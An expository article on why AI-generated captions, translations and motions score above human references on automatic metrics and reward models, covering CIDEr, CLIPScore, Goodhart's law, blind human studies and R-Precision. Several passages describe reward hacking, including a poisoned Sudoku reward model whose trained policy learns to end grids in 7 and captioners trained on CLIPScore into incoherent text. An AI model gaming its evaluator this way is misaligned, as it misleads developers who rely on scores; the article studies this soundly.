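# When AI outputs score higher than human references on learned metrics

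## What a learned metric measures and how a human reference gets a score

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare passages from published English translations of recent novels with AI translations of the same passages. The readers chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons, but every automatic metric the researchers ran on those passages gave the AI version the better average score.

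An automatic metric scores a caption, translation or answer without a person having to read it. Researchers use these metrics because human ratings are slow and expensive, and because training a system can require scores for a very large number of drafts. A learned metric uses a trained model to predict how good people would find an output. Most datasets in this area also include a human reference, which is a caption, translation, summary or answer that a person wrote and that the dataset treats as the correct or model answer. Systems now often score higher than the reference, even though one would expect it to score at or near the top. The score alone is not enough to determine whether the system's output is better or the metric is wrong.

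### Metrics, reward models and judges

The older metrics are formulas that aren't learned from data. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with one or more references. CIDEr does something similar for image captions and gives more weight to rarer sequences. Both are reference-based, meaning they need a human text to compare against. COMET, a learned metric for translation, is also reference-based. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) explains that COMET turns the source sentence, the candidate translation and the reference into vectors and learns to predict human quality ratings.

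A reference-free metric takes only the input and the output. COMET-QE keeps COMET's design and its training on human ratings but drops the reference. Other reference-free metrics aren't trained on ratings. Prism-src is a translation model trained on ordinary translated text, and it scores a translation by the average log-probability it assigns to the words, given the source. CLIPScore measures how well a text fits an image. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), it is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, produces for the text and the image. Deutsch and colleagues point out that any reference-free metric can also be used to generate outputs, by searching for the one that maximizes it. The metric's own underlying model is therefore the best possible system under that metric.

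A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to score outputs, and developers use it to train or select other models. The usual training data are pairs: a person looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, links those choices to a score *r* for each output:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

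Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) built its reward models from GPT-3 language models with an extra output that returns a single number. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a reward model for images on around 5 million pairs of votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. Only differences between rewards are meaningful. If one output's reward is 1 higher than another's, the model predicts that people would choose it about 73% of the time.

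A judge model is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. It often gets no special training, only written criteria. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) lists one of the exceptions, Prometheus 2, whose developers fine-tuned it on feedback data to assign grades and to rank pairs.

Metrics and reward models are the same kind of object, since both take generated content and return a number for its quality. Yet two literatures study them almost separately. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) traced citations and found that fewer than 10% of the papers that either field cites come from the other. Gehrmann also ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared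 with 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. For Chinese-to-English, it scored only 59%, compared with GPT-4o's 77%. The split between the fields makes high scores harder to interpret, because the two can describe the same underlying error differently, one as a metric's bias against human text and the other as "reward hacking". The only difference may be the optimization pressure, meaning how hard someone has trained or selected the outputs to raise the score.

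### Scoring the human text

The reference score is the score the metric gives the human reference when it grades the reference exactly as it grades a system's output. For a reference-based metric this takes some care, because a reference compared with itself earns full marks whatever its quality. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, used datasets with several human texts per item. They took out each set of human texts in turn, treated it as if a system had written it, scored it against the remaining sets, and averaged:

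$$L_M = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} M\big(R_i,\ \{R_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

Here *M* is the metric and *C* is the number of reference sets. The system is scored against the same reduced sets, so neither side has more texts to match. On COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each, people scored 0.88 on CIDEr and a captioning system scored 1.05. The system also scored higher on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations (0.61 to 0.55). But on a Chinese–English translation test with four references, people scored slightly higher than Google Translate on CIDEr (2.20 to 2.13) and lower on BLEU (38.2 to 41.8).

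This procedure measures how closely one person's wording resembles other people's. A caption tends to score lower for mentioning a detail the other four left out, even if that detail is correct and useful.

Some translation tests have only two or three human translations of each text. One can then serve as the reference while the metric scores another, and swapping them shows whether the result depends on which one is the reference. *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (2021) did this with data from WMT, the annual machine translation competition. Almost all the metrics overrated machine translations relative to human ones, compared with human ratings, whichever human translation was the reference.

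A reference-free metric can score a human translation using only the source text, without a second human translation. Deutsch and colleagues used Prism-src to score translations of a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has a bad hangover. The human translation got −1.6, while a translation in which the man has "one powerful cat" got a better score of −0.4. (The German word *Kater* can mean "hangover" or "tomcat".) The human references also scored low overall, with only one of the German-to-English systems from the 2019 competition scoring below them on Prism-src.

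The reference can also be one side of a comparison. A judge reads the human text and the system's text and picks one, and the system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. A win rate of 50% means parity. In Ferstler and colleagues' test, human judges picked the AI translation in 250 of 772 comparisons, a win rate of about 32%. The human text gets no score of its own, so the win rate depends on the judge and on which texts were paired.

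A human reference's score is open to doubt however it is computed, because a metric can rank machines well against each other and still misplace human work. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), translation metrics agreed much less with expert ratings once the researchers added human translations to the pool, because the experts rated the human translations clearly above the machine ones and the metrics did not.

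### Four readings of a score above the reference

The simplest explanation for a higher AI score is that the AI output is better. Ferstler and colleagues' readers favored the human translators overall, but for one of the 15 novels, *Hooked*, they chose the AI version in 88% of judgments, and both of the book's readers favored it. A metric that scores the AI version of *Hooked* higher agrees with those readers.

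The reference may also be poor. People produce references for whatever pay and time are on offer, and the results vary a great deal. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) uses four human translations of the same texts, which range from the work of generic translation vendors to that of academics who study translation. A system could produce a better translation than the vendors' and still be far worse than the academics'. Poor references could also affect Deutsch and colleagues' results. They considered it very likely that their references were better than the systems' outputs, and they checked output quality with other automatic metrics because new human ratings would have cost too much. The error in the cat example is clear without a rating, but the averages are less secure because they depend on the references being better.

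Some metrics reward something other than quality. Caglayan and colleagues submitted the single sentence "A man is playing" as the caption for every video in a test set and got a BLEU score of 30.6, compared with 47.9 for a leading system. Learned evaluators can also misjudge quality. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) paired clean images with visibly malformed ones and found that existing reward models often scored the malformed image as high or higher. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model marked human-written stories down relative to AI stories, disagreeing with human raters, although the texts didn't indicate who wrote them. The paper attributes the gap to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor text from itself or from similar models. Errors like these can lift ordinary outputs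 above the reference even when no one has tried to raise their scores.

On the last reading, the outputs scored highest because selection, whether deliberate or through training, favored the metric's mistakes. Evaluator exploitation is a gain in score that comes from the evaluator's errors rather than from better outputs. It often starts from a bias that looks harmless. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that gave higher scores to images with people in them. The image generator trained against it sometimes added people when the prompt had not asked for any.

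*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) tests a learned reward on Sudoku, where anyone can check whether an answer is valid. A small model completed partly filled grids, and a reward model scored each finished grid by estimating the probability that it was valid. The reward model had been trained on a million examples, among which the researchers planted 500 invalid grids labeled "valid". All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other example did. The reward model was right on 99.3% of the test examples, which most developers would take as a reason to trust it. But after the first model was trained to maximize this reward, around 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, even though its average reward rose above 0.8. A model trained only to imitate the examples labeled "valid" had produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

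Several explanations for a higher AI score can be true at once, as with the translated novels. The AI system had reviewed its own drafts with a modified version of LiTransProQA, a metric in which a language model answers questions about a translation, and revised the passages that failed. LiTransProQA later gave the AI text 0.996 and the human text 0.920. Some of that lead may come from exploiting the metric. But the AI text also scored higher on MetricX-QE and COMETKiwi, which weren't used in the revisions, so it must also have features that raise metric scores without appealing to readers. For *Hooked*, the AI version may have deserved its higher scores. The evidence from readers is also limited, because when they judged whole excerpts of about 8,000 words, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 cases, which is not a statistically significant margin.

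### Score, quality and error

Goodhart's law, in its popular version, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers start using it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the simplest, selecting by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the proxy but not the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims manipulates the proxy. The regressional form affects every inexact metric, and a small calculation shows how far it can mislead.

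Let score = quality + error. Suppose that both parts follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that human work averages 0 on each. A model does clearly worse work, with an average quality of −1.5. Its average error is 0, so the metric has no bias for or against it. The model writes *n* outputs and submits the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-*n* sampling. With *n* = 10 the steps are these:

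1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the model's scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414.
2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.539 standard deviations above the mean. That is 1.539 × 1.414 ≈ 2.18 points.
3. The submitted output therefore scores −1.5 + 2.18 ≈ 0.68 on average, which puts it ahead of the human average.
4. Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of such a gain is real: the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus error. Here that is one half, or 1.09 points.
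5. The submitted output's quality is therefore −1.5 + 1.09 ≈ −0.41, which is still below the human average.

The same steps give the other rows:

| Samples drawn (*n*) | Model's score minus human average | Model's quality minus human average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 5 | +0.14 | −0.68 |
| 10 | +0.68 | −0.41 |
| 100 | +2.05 | +0.27 |
| 1,000 | +3.08 | +0.79 |

The model starts to outscore the human reference at five samples, but its output doesn't become better until about 37. Between those points, the worse output gets the higher score. At 100 samples the model's output is better, but its lead in score is more than seven times its lead in quality.

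This metric is decent by the usual standards. Its scores have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with quality across the model's outputs, according to the formula in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Its error averages zero until selection begins. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased for an option picked because its estimate was highest.

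The same equation also covers the other readings. If the metric favors the style of the model's text, adding a constant bonus of 2 to its error term, a single unselected output scores 0.5 higher than the reference even though its quality is 1.5 lower. If there is no bonus but the stored reference is careless work with a quality of −2, the single output again scores 0.5 higher. In this case it is better than the reference, though still far below ordinary human work.

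Quality keeps rising with *n* in the table because the errors are normally distributed, a case that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls benign. With heavy-tailed errors, quality may not keep rising, and Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization, in which quality peaks and then falls as the score climbs. Even in the benign case, a higher score does not always mean higher quality. The model's work was worse than the human reference when its score led by 0.68 and better when it led by 2.05. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many samples the model drew or having someone judge the outputs without the metric.

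## Image captions, short and detailed

In the 2015 captioning challenge on the COCO photographs, some models outscored the human captions on BLEU, CIDEr and two similar metrics, but none did when people judged the captions (González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues, *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, 2022). In 2025, people who looked at the pictures rated long descriptions by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, as good as human descriptions or better.

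### How CIDEr works

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, set out to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe an image. Their metric is a fixed formula, but developers went on to train captioning models directly on it, using the score as the reward. The calculation has four steps:

1. Reduce every word to its stem, then list all the sequences of one to four words in the candidate caption and in each reference.
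2. Give each sequence *k* in a sentence *s* a weight, which is its share of the sentence's sequences multiplied by its rarity across the dataset:

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \times \log\frac{|I|}{|I_k|}$$

3. For each sequence length *n*, take the cosine similarity between the candidate's weights and those of each of the *m* references, and average:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g^n(c),\ g^n(s_j)\big)$$

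4. Average the results for the four lengths.

Here *h* is the number of occurrences, |*I*| is the number of images, and |*I*ₖ| is the number of images with at least one reference containing the sequence. A sequence that occurs in the references for every image gets a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. In a set of 5,000 images, a sequence that occurs in the references for 50 images gets twice the weight of one that occurs in the references for 500.

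Vedantam and colleagues expected people to game CIDEr. They noticed that repeating words likely to match could sometimes raise a long caption's score. Their adjusted version, CIDEr-D, drops the stemming, penalizes captions whose length differs from the reference's, and gives no credit for repeating a phrase more often than the reference does. It also multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually multiply by a further 100, so scores of 1.05 and 105 are the same, and the maximum on the larger scale is 1,000.

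CIDEr's designers said that it measures "human-likeness", and warned that this often differs from what people like. They asked the people writing the references for descriptions that others would also be likely to give. To test the metric, they had workers read one reference and two candidate captions, without seeing the image, and choose the candidate more similar to the reference. CIDEr picked the majority's choice 84% of the time, which is good evidence that it measures agreement with a consensus, but much weaker evidence that a higher-scoring caption describes the picture better.

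### Why a bland caption can beat every person

Imagine each caption as a point in space, with similar captions close together. People's captions for one photograph scatter around a center *c*, at an average squared distance of *s*². If two people write captions *x* and *y* independently, their deviations from the center add up:

$$E\|x - y\|^2 = 2s^2 \qquad\qquad E\|c - y\|^2 = s^2$$

A caption at the center is therefore closer to the references than the typical human caption, with half the average squared distance. No individual person's caption can be closer, because a caption at distance *d* from the center has an average squared distance of *d*² + *s*² from other people's captions, which is never less than the center's *s*². The same formula applies to a machine caption, so it is closer to the references than the typical human caption whenever *d* is smaller than *s*. The calculation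 ignores why the human captions differ, such as whether someone was careless or noticed something important that everyone else missed.

CIDEr uses cosines instead of distances, but the result is similar. If every caption's vector is scaled to length 1 and the average of those vectors has length *r*, then two people's captions have an average cosine of *r*². A caption pointing in the average direction gets *r*, which is larger because *r* is below 1. In one test on COCO, human captions scored about 110 out of 1,000, an average similarity of 0.11. Ignoring CIDEr-D's adjustments, a caption pointing exactly in the average direction could score up to about 330. There may be no real sentence with that vector, but a system could still score well above people without describing the image any better.

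Captioning models tend toward the center anyway, because they learn to predict the words that many different people would use and then output a highly probable sentence. (Translation researchers use the same effect deliberately when they generate many candidates and keep the most central one.)

*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a broken fire hydrant sprays water across a street and creates a rainbow. One machine caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", scored 205.2 on CIDEr. Another, identical except for "spewing" instead of "spraying", scored 139.2. The human caption scored lowest, at 120.5, although it was the only one to mention the rainbow, the most striking detail in the picture. All three captions are accurate, but human graders gave the machine captions only 3 out of 5 for coverage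 because they leave out the rainbow.

### The same captions graded by people

The hydrant example comes from THumB, a set of human ratings that Kasai and colleagues produced for 500 COCO test images. For each image, they took one human caption and the outputs of four captioning models, shuffled them, and graded them without knowing the source of each. They scored precision (whether the caption is accurate) and recall (whether it covers what matters in the picture) from 1 to 5, averaged the two, and subtracted points for bad grammar, wordiness or offensive language. A second annotator checked each score. Each image's other four human captions served as references for the metrics that needed them.

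| Captions by | Human rating (out of 5) | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.56 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.25 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.21 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.06 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 3.88 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

The graders clearly ranked the human captions first, but by CIDEr score they came next to last. On the public COCO leaderboard, which also used CIDEr, the human entry ranked 250th. Machine captions fell short on accuracy and coverage, and they often failed on unusual scenes, where readers most need to know the unusual part. For a picture of a tennis player celebrating in front of a crowd, all four models wrote that a man was holding a racket on a tennis court.

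The study has two weaknesses. Four of its authors did the grading, and they replaced the human caption for 13% of the images because the original would have scored below 4. They did this to remove careless work by crowdworkers, but it raises the human average. The replacements probably don't explain the whole gap, though. To account for a lead of 0.31 points over all 500 images, they would have to score on average about 2.4 points more than the captions they replaced. If the new captions were of average human quality, the old ones must have averaged about 2.2. Even a useless but true caption such as "there is something on something" gets a 3 under these rules, so almost all of the discarded captions would have had to be badly wrong.

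Up-Down is the most informative of the models because it was the only one not trained on CIDEr. The graders rated it 0.68 points below people, yet it almost tied with them on CIDEr and beat them on BLEU. So a much weaker system could match people on CIDEr without being trained on it, as the consensus effect predicts. The other three models, which were trained on CIDEr, scored 17 to 30 points higher than people on it. They were also better captioners than Up-Down, so we can't tell from the table how much of their lead came from that training.

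González-Chávez and colleagues looked at another model trained on CIDEr, the Meshed-Memory Transformer, which then ranked first in the world on that metric. Many of its captions looked incomplete, and they suspected that it had overfitted to the reward. But when they mixed its captions with human ones, neither BERTScore nor CLIPScore could reliably separate the two. People could tell them apart in *VCRScore*, where Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma (2024) had four raters grade captions for 100 COCO images twice, three months apart. The Meshed-Memory Transformer's captions averaged 65.6 out of 100, and the human captions averaged 88.7. Newer models came much closer, with 86.5 for OFA and 82.3 for BLIP2. With only 100 images, the gap between the human captions and OFA's is too small to be reliable, so short captions may have been near parity by then, years after the metrics first indicated it.

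### Training on CLIPScore instead

CLIPScore avoids the consensus effect because it doesn't use references. CLIP, the model behind it, learned from 400 million images and captions collected from the web, and its training pushed the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric for an image vector *v* and a caption vector *c*:

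$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\ 0)$$

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the usual range of values to roughly 0 to 1. CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.51 with a standard set of expert ratings, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr. Hessel and colleagues also tested it on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, with two machine captions for each. In 86% of cases, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most of the three human raters preferred. The metric is still widely used. Gomes, Zerva and Martins found in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) that scores from larger CLIP models agree better with human ratings.

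In THumB, human captions scored highest on CLIPScore, but by only 0.007. On the variant that also uses references, they tied with VinVL-large. CLIPScore is also weak on grammar. González-Chávez and colleagues shuffled 25%, 50% or all of the words in human captions and ranked the results with each metric. CLIPScore's ranking had a correlation of only 0.23 with the correct order, compared with 0.71 for BERTScore. A metric with this weakness can still be useful for grading fluent captions, but training a model on it does little to keep the model's captions fluent.

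Hessel and colleagues had suggested using CLIPScore as a training reward, and Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried it in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. They first trained a captioner to imitate COCO's human captions, then continued training it with different rewards. They also ran a retrieval test, in which CLIP uses a caption to find the matching image among the test images.

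| Final training stage | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore reward | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar reward | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |
| (Human captions) | – | – | 29.5% |

Unlike THumB, the first two rows isolate the effect of training on CIDEr. With the same model and data, this training raised CIDEr by almost 15 points. CLIPScore, which measures how well a caption matches its image and was held out of training, did not improve.

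Training on CLIPScore raised the captions well above the human ones in the retrieval test, but the text became incoherent. One caption for a picture of an airport started with rows of parked planes and ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CIDEr dropped sharply to 11.2. The retrieval test didn't reveal the problem because it also used CLIP, so it was likely to share the reward's errors.

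To repair the grammar, Cho and colleagues trained a small add-on to CLIP's text model to estimate the probability *g* that a caption was intact. They made the damaged examples by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human captions. The new reward was 2 × CLIPScore + *g*. Most of the broken text disappeared, and the captions still beat the human ones at retrieval.

Some of that remaining lead reflects real detail. COCO's crowdworkers were told not to describe unimportant details, so a reference can be a good caption and still fit many similar photographs. For one street scene, the repaired model's caption included a blue sign that none of the five references mentioned. Cho and colleagues collected more detailed human descriptions of 1,000 images, and the repaired model's captions matched these better than the CIDEr-trained model's did. In a test on 50 images, people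 preferred the repaired model's captions in 51% of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained model's in 31%, with the rest tied. This supports CLIPScore plus grammar as a better reward than CIDEr, but the test included no human captions, so it doesn't show whether the model wrote better captions than people.

### Long descriptions and human votes

COCO captions average about ten words, too few to show what a modern vision-language model can do. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared detailed image descriptions from 14 such models and from humans. The images came from DOCCI, a dataset that pairs each image with a long, carefully written human description. Annotators saw an image with two anonymous descriptions and chose the better one or declared a tie. Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 votes and used the Bradley–Terry model to rank the human descriptions together with the 14 models.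 GPT-4o ranked level with the human descriptions or slightly ahead, while most of the open-weight models were well behind.

The metrics did badly on these texts. CLIPScore comparisons matched the human verdict in only 32.5% of cases, about what guessing among three outcomes would give, and in just 26.6% of the pairs with the largest difference in quality. CLIPScore's ranking of the models had a correlation of −0.57 with the human ranking, so better models tended to score lower. CIDEr's correlation was also negative, at −0.28. Cheng and colleagues conclude that CLIP-type models can't match the fine details of a long description to the image. When GPT-4o was the judge and had the human description to consult, the correlation was 0.94. GPT-4o's own placing is based on human votes, so these results don't affect it.

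Those votes came from graduate students in natural language processing, including the paper's first four authors. They had training and written guidelines, and they spent an average of 142 seconds on each comparison. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed 78% of the time. But they are a narrow group, and as specialists in language models they could probably often guess which text was human, even with the names hidden. GPT-4o's descriptions often open with "The image depicts", and one of the human texts contains the typo "yahct". It's hard to know which side such guesses would favor.

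The number of votes also limits the result's precision. Fifteen entrants make 105 pairings, so each pairing received about 62 votes on average, although the platform directed more votes to pairs whose order was uncertain. With 62 votes, a win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The ranking is more precise than that because it pools votes across opponents, but it is still safer to read the result as "comparable to people" than as "better than people".

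Length is a more serious concern. The guidelines told annotators not to favor longer descriptions, and to mark down a noticeably overlong one when two were otherwise similar. But always choosing the longer description would have matched 58.5% of their verdicts, not far below the 62.8% that GPT-4o matched when judging without the human description. Longer descriptions may have won because they contained more correct information, or because annotators liked length despite the instructions. This matters less for the comparison with people, because GPT-4o's descriptions were closer in length to the human ones than any other model's.

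Cheng and colleagues also looked at what the human writers had missed. In a picture of a puppy under a tree, GPT-4o mentioned the house and garden in the background, which the human writer left out. In a picture of a yacht at a dock, it mentioned posters in the windows of a nearby building. But the human writer had described large nets hanging between the metal columns above the yacht, and GPT-4o mentioned the columns but not the nets. The paper presents both pictures as cases where GPT-4o did better, so they show how it can win but not how often it does. GPT-4o also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In a picture of a car wedged under the back of a pickup truck, it described the wrong end of the car as being off the ground.

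### Comparisons with newer models

Newer models very probably describe images better than GPT-4o. An automated version of *CapArena* uses a judge model to compare a system's descriptions with those of three fixed models, including GPT-4o. The score is the system's average win-rate margin over the three. *ReflectCAP* (2026) reports a score of 70.0 for GPT-5.2. Even if GPT-5.2 had won every comparison with the other two models, it would have needed a 10-point margin over GPT-4o to reach that average. However, the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which is from the same company as GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and judge models have biases.

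Comparisons with human-written captions are less common. *RubiCap* (2026) compares its model's captions with expert-written ones from the PixMoCap dataset, but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. *VELA* (2025) collected human ratings of long captions by ten models, but used human descriptions only as references.

In *MONET* (2026), which covers 5,000 images, human voters preferred the longer captions by Gemini and InternVL3-8B to the captions originally stored with the images. Three CLIP-like models, including LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer text, ranked the captions in the same order. In *CapArena*, by contrast, a score based on LongCLIP correlated negatively with human rankings. The results may differ because *MONET* mostly compares long captions with short ones, while every entrant in *CapArena* wrote long ones. CLIP-like models may be able to tell a detailed caption from a sparse one but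 unable to rank two detailed ones.

Developers also still train captioners on imperfect rewards. In *VCap* (2026), people ranked the captions of five recent models on 500 images, and the reward used to train the paper's own model agreed with them on 61.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The annotators still ranked the trained model first, so the reward's errors had not ruined its captions at that level of optimization. The ranking included no human captions.

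That leaves *CapArena* as the main evidence that machines have caught up with people at describing images. Its procedure is close to the one that overturned the COCO result, and Cheng and colleagues modeled their guidelines partly on THumB's. In both studies, people looked at the image, read captions without being told who wrote them, and judged accuracy and coverage. The 2021 judges rated human captions above those of models that had scored up to 30 CIDEr points higher, while the 2025 judges rated GPT-4o level with people. Neither the consensus effect nor CLIP's errors can explain the 2025 result, because no metric was used in the judging. However, *CapArena* compared the models with only one existing human description per image, written for a dataset and not in response to the prompts the models received. A stricter test would give new writers the same prompts and use judges who weren't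 involved in the study.

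## Retrieval scores: generated motions, images and passages

A text-to-motion system takes a sentence such as "a person walks in a circle" and produces an animated figure that acts it out. Researchers mostly test these systems on HumanML3D, a set of 14,616 motions and 44,970 written descriptions. *Generating Diverse and Natural 3D Human Motions from Text* (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the dataset and the evaluator that most later papers use. By 2024, some generated motions scored higher than recordings of real people on that evaluator's test of how well a motion fits its text. In a blind study published in 2026, people compared the two and preferred the real recordings.

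### How R-Precision works

The test is called R-Precision. It measures how often an evaluator, given an output, picks its true description from a small pool. The evaluator has two encoders, one for text and one for motion, which learn from matched pairs as CLIP does and turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Grading a motion takes four steps, using the pool of 32 descriptions given in *LUMA* (2025):

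1. Encode the motion as a vector *m*.
2. Put its true description in a pool with 31 descriptions of other motions, and encode all 32.
3. Rank the descriptions by the distance between their vectors and *m*.
4. Count a success if the true description comes first.

Top-1 R-Precision is the share of successes over *N* motions:

$$R@1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\|m_i - t_i\| < \min_{j \neq i}\|m_i - t_j\|\,\Big]$$

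Here *tᵢ* is the vector of the true description and the *tⱼ* are the vectors of the other 31 descriptions. Top-3 R-Precision also counts a success when the true description comes second or third. Random guessing would give a top-1 score of 1/32, or about 0.03.

Researchers get the reference score by putting the real motions through the same steps. On HumanML3D, real motions score 0.511, so the evaluator picks the wrong description for almost half of them. This did not look like a problem at first, because generated motions scored even lower. Those from *TM2T* (2022), a system that also writes descriptions of motions, scored 0.424. *TM2T* treated the high R-Precision of real descriptions as evidence that the evaluator worked.

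### Why real motions score only 0.511

One likely reason is that the descriptions are vague. If a pool contains both "a person walks forward" and "someone is walking", even a perfect evaluator would often have to guess between them. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RoleMotion*, say that existing annotations are ambiguous and sometimes wrong, especially about which side of the body moves and in which direction. For their own dataset, they wrote detailed descriptions first, then had six actors perform them, and re-recorded any performance that didn't match its description.

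Real motions scored much higher on the new dataset than on HumanML3D. With the standard evaluator's design, top-1 R-Precision was 0.820 on the new dataset and 0.511 on HumanML3D. Peng and colleagues also built a stronger evaluator, which reached 0.939 on their own data but only 0.505 on HumanML3D. Since the stronger evaluator didn't raise the HumanML3D score, the data seems to be the main limit. The two datasets aren't entirely comparable, though, because the new one expands each of about 500 types of behavior into many similar motions. Its test motions may therefore closely resemble those the evaluator trained on.

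There is also evidence that the evaluator itself is flawed. In *Local Action-Guided Motion Diffusion Model for Text-to-Motion Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2024) selected the HumanML3D test motions with at least 150 frames and three or more actions. Longer descriptions give an evaluator more information, so if vagueness were the only problem, we would expect the score for real motions to rise. It fell to 0.456, though some of these descriptions may share actions, which would make them harder to tell apart.

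A more direct test comes from Meng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Diffusion for Text-Driven Human Motion Generation*. HumanML3D stores each frame as 263 numbers, but software needs only 67 of them to draw the figure. The others are mostly velocities and joint rotations, which duplicate information in the first 67. Meng and colleagues took real motions and damaged one group of numbers at a time:

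| Change to the real motions | Top-1 R-Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.511 |
| Noise added to the numbers that draw the figure | 0.442 |
| Noise added to the redundant numbers | 0.310 |
| Numbers that draw the figure replaced with noise | 0.264 |
| Redundant numbers replaced with noise | 0.154 |

The last row is the most striking, because a viewer would see exactly the same animation as before. The evaluator scored motions with this invisible damage lower than motions whose visible movement had been destroyed. There are about three times as many redundant numbers as essential ones, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, a motion's score clearly depends heavily on things no viewer can see.

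### Systems that outscore real people

Top-1 R-Precision for real motions and several systems is as follows:

| Motions | HumanML3D | KIT-ML | Motion-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.511 | 0.424 | 0.510 |
| T2M-GPT | 0.492 | 0.416 | 0.370 |
| MoMask | 0.521 | 0.433 | 0.287 |
| DiMo | 0.528 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MotionGPT3 | 0.553 | 0.456 | – |
| RawMo | 0.615 | 0.488 | – |

KIT-ML is a smaller, older set of motions, and Motion-X is a larger one whose movements software estimated from video. Most of these figures come from *DiMo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), and RawMo's come from *Back to Raw Motion* (Chen, Do and Kim, 2026). Other systems also score above the human reference on HumanML3D, including MotionCLR, which *Riemannian Motion Generation* (2026) lists at 0.544.

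MoMask's lead of 0.010 disappeared when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the system's results in *Spatial-Temporal Multi-Scale Quantization for Flexible Motion Generation*. They got 0.504, slightly below real motion. RawMo's lead of 0.104 is about ten times as large, and a difference between runs can't explain it.

Generated motions don't always score higher than real ones. On Motion-X, all three systems that Zhang and colleagues tested scored far below real motion. MoMask fell the most, from 0.521 on HumanML3D to 0.287. Researchers have spent years improving their systems on HumanML3D and KIT-ML and publishing the designs that scored best. Motion-X had no standard test, and Zhang and colleagues had to retrain the older systems on it themselves. The systems may have scored lower because they were tuned less for Motion-X, but the dataset may also be harder to learn from.

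### The blind study

Zhang and colleagues ran their study because DiMo had a lower R-Precision than some competing systems, and they doubted that the metric reflected what people see. Raters read a text prompt, watched two or three animations side by side, in random order and without the systems' names, and picked the one that fit the text best.

| Comparison | Samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real motion and MotionGPT3 | 200 | 74% to 26% |
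| Real motion and DiMo | 200 | 60% to 40% |
| DiMo, MotionGPT3 and MotionGPT | 1,060 | 39.6%, 32.8% and 27.6% |

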